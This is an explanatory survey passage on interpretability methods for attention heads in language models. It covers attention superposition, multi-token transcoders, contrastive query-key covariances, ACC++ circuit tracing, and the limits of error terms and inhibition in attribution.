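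The attention superposition hypothesis holds that a model spreads one attention function over several heads, and that each head takes part in several functions. Suppose that at the token "streets", one head divides its attention equally between "Paris" and "Rainy", and another between "Rainy" and "streets". If their OV circuits write the same kind of information with opposite signs, the contributions from "Rainy" cancel. Together, the two heads compare "Paris" with "streets", although neither head's attention pattern shows this.

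In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported tests of the idea on an 18-layer language model. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Their main tool, the multi-token transcoder, learns to imitate an attention layer in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the residual stream at each source position into feature activations.
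2. Each feature moves to later positions with its own attention pattern, which is a learned mixture of the patterns of the layer's real heads. The mixture can include negative amounts.
3. A decoder turns the features that arrive at each position into a prediction of the layer's output.

With 100,000 features, many of the patterns were easy to interpret. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads, often in nearly the same mixture. Other features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single softmax head can do.

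Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition across heads. A restricted model should do somewhat worse in any case, because it has fewer ways to fit the data, so the ratio doesn't measure how much features are spread across heads. The less interpretable features are better evidence, though the researchers judged interpretability by inspection.

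Functions may also spread across layers. When the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together, it needed roughly half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer at equal error. An analyst who studies one layer at a time could therefore see only fragments of a function.

These results show a further risk in naming a head after its attention pattern. Besides having other roles, an "induction head" may share its best-known role with other heads. Kamath and colleagues say that their own labels describe a head's role on the prompt under study. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads in large models, following earlier displays that show how a feature or neuron behaves across the full range of text. A name that still fits a head across that range deserves more confidence than one based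 on a few heatmaps, but examining heads one at a time can miss a function that several heads perform only in combination.

### Looking for a feature that you can name

Two methods published in 2026 study queries and keys without training an autoencoder. The first requires the analyst to choose a feature in advance. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries, each with a key that matches it on the chosen feature and a key that doesn't. Ideally the two keys are alike in every other respect. They then average the products of queries and keys in each group and subtract:

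ΔC = E[qᵀk | match] − E[qᵀk | no match]

The result is a table with a row for each entry of the query and a column for each entry of the key. Anything common to both groups cancels, so what remains reflects the chosen feature. Singular value decomposition breaks the table into pairs of directions, one in the queries and one in the keys, ranked by importance. The number of pairs needed to account for nearly all of the table is its rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the head uses for the feature.

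They first tried the method on single heads trained on artificial data, where they knew the true features. It found the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all of them. When they swapped the features' coordinates between two keys, all the attention moved from one key to the other. When the features needed more dimensions than the head had, they overlapped, and the method no longer recovered their true ranks.

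They then applied it to heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B that attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, ΔC had rank 1 for each of the five categories tested. This may partly follow from the method. If the query hardly varies among prompts that ask for fruits, ΔC is close to the outer product of one query vector and one difference between keys, which always has rank 1. The intervention is more informative. Exchanging coordinates along the five recovered directions moved much more attention to an item of another category than exchanging them along five random directions did, although some attention stayed where it was.

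Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds a particular object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had shown that models look up such facts partly by order in the list and partly by the identity of the named object. In the heads that find the right box, order usually occupied two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either one moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. Changing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The order directions also worked for objects the researchers had not used to find them.

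Because the query is now a sum of an order part, an identity part and a remainder, the score can be divided in the same way. In one prompt, part of the score still came from the remainder, and the order part favoured a wrong box. This mistake was not visible after the softmax because the right box still had the highest total score. The split depends on which part the analyst removes first, since the order and identity directions can overlap.

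### Tracing the cause of one attention weight

The second method, ACC++, works in the opposite direction, starting from an attention weight and looking for its causes. ACC stands for attention-causal communication, an earlier method that Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, set out to improve. It takes its directions from the head's weights, again through a singular value decomposition:

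W_Q W_Kᵀ = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each u_k is a direction that the head reads in the query's residual stream, v_k is its partner on the key side, and σ_k is the strength of the match. The procedure for one attention link is then:

1. Write the residual stream as a sum of the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, plus the embedding.
2. Treat what each component writes along each direction as a separate candidate signal.
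3. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, taking the softmax into account.
4. Remove the signals one at a time, most important first, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed signals explain why the head attends where it does. Repeating the procedure on the heads that wrote them gives a circuit for a single prompt. For their main task, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times an even share of attention, so a position that can attend to 20 tokens has a threshold of 0.125. A lower threshold gives a larger circuit.

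Step 3 accounts for the competition described earlier. It credits a signal that lowers a rival token's score, but not one that raises all scores equally. The method also handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the token vectors before the split.

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, ACC++ found smaller circuits than the earlier method. In GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 205 components to 85 and from 639 links to 154. In Gemma-2 2B, links fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used a single direction. Smaller circuits are easier to read, but the set of causes found may not be the only one, because the procedure stops at the first set whose removal is enough.

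The researchers had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest, then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random texts. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to beat chance to pass. The largest of the three models had the lowest share, which is a reason for caution, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

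The method found that head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, attends to the correct name for different reasons depending on whether that name comes first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head attends from the final "to" to "Kelly". Four earlier heads had marked "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head had suppressed "Jack". When the correct name comes first, it can't be the second item, so the head instead responds to more general signals about sentence structure. Its attention map looks similar in both cases because it still attends from "to" to the correct name.

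Two other studies support this finding, using different tools on the same small model. Ge and colleagues had reported that the two orders use the same heads but different features, with one feature for a name that follows "and" and another for the main topic of the text. Kissane and colleagues found that the model tracks which name comes after "and". The dependence on name order doesn't hold in every model, since the circuits in Pythia-160M varied more with the wording of the sentence.

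Here is how the two new methods compare:

| | Contrastive covariance | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A feature chosen in advance and many matching and non-matching pairs | One run on one prompt and a threshold |
| What it finds | The directions that carry the feature in a head's queries and keys | The components and directions that cause an attention weight |
| How researchers tested it | Artificial data with known features, then exchanges between keys, compared with random directions | Removal or strengthening of signals, compared with random signals |
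| What it can miss | Features that nobody thought to look for | The reasons why an MLP wrote a signal |

In tests of ACC++, removing or strengthening its signals changed performance on the name task much more than doing the same to random signals. The residual stream stayed almost the same. This makes it less likely that the interventions simply broke the model.

ACC++ also assumes that the head's own directions correspond to meaningful features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives evidence for this from a model with known features, where the directions aligned with the features during training. But according to the paper, nobody can confirm the match conclusively in a real model without already knowing how the model represents the feature. One feature may also be split among several directions, because a singular value decomposition always produces directions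 at right angles to one another, and a model's features need not be at right angles.

### Error terms and inhibition

In a QK attribution, the autoencoder's errors compound. Suppose the features account for 80% of the relevant part of the query's vector and 80% of the key's. Then only 64% of the score comes from pairs of features, and the other 36% involves an error on at least one side. Nobody can interpret the terms that contain errors, so a trace that reaches a large one has to stop, as in the multiple-choice example.

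Inhibition is easy to overlook because it happens at positions that receive little attention. "Streets" has a score of 1.05 for itself. Suppose this is the sum of 3.05 from several matches and −2.0 from a feature that reduces the head's attention to its own position. Without the negative term, the weight on "Paris" would fall from 0.70 to 0.43. The high weight on "Paris" is therefore partly due to the key at "streets", which a list of the largest terms for "Paris" would omit. Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter. ACC++ can attribute attention to such an effect, but only for the attention link that the analyst chose to trace.

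A more ambitious goal is to rebuild a head's whole attention pattern from a small set of interpretable matches. Jermyn and colleagues tried to do this by learning pairs of features, one for queries and one for keys. With a single direction for each feature, they couldn't reproduce the patterns accurately without using too many features at once. About 1,000 features for induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't help. They suspected that single directions were too simple and turned to features with several dimensions. The later finding that heads use nine or ten dimensions to match an object's identity lends some support to that suspicion.
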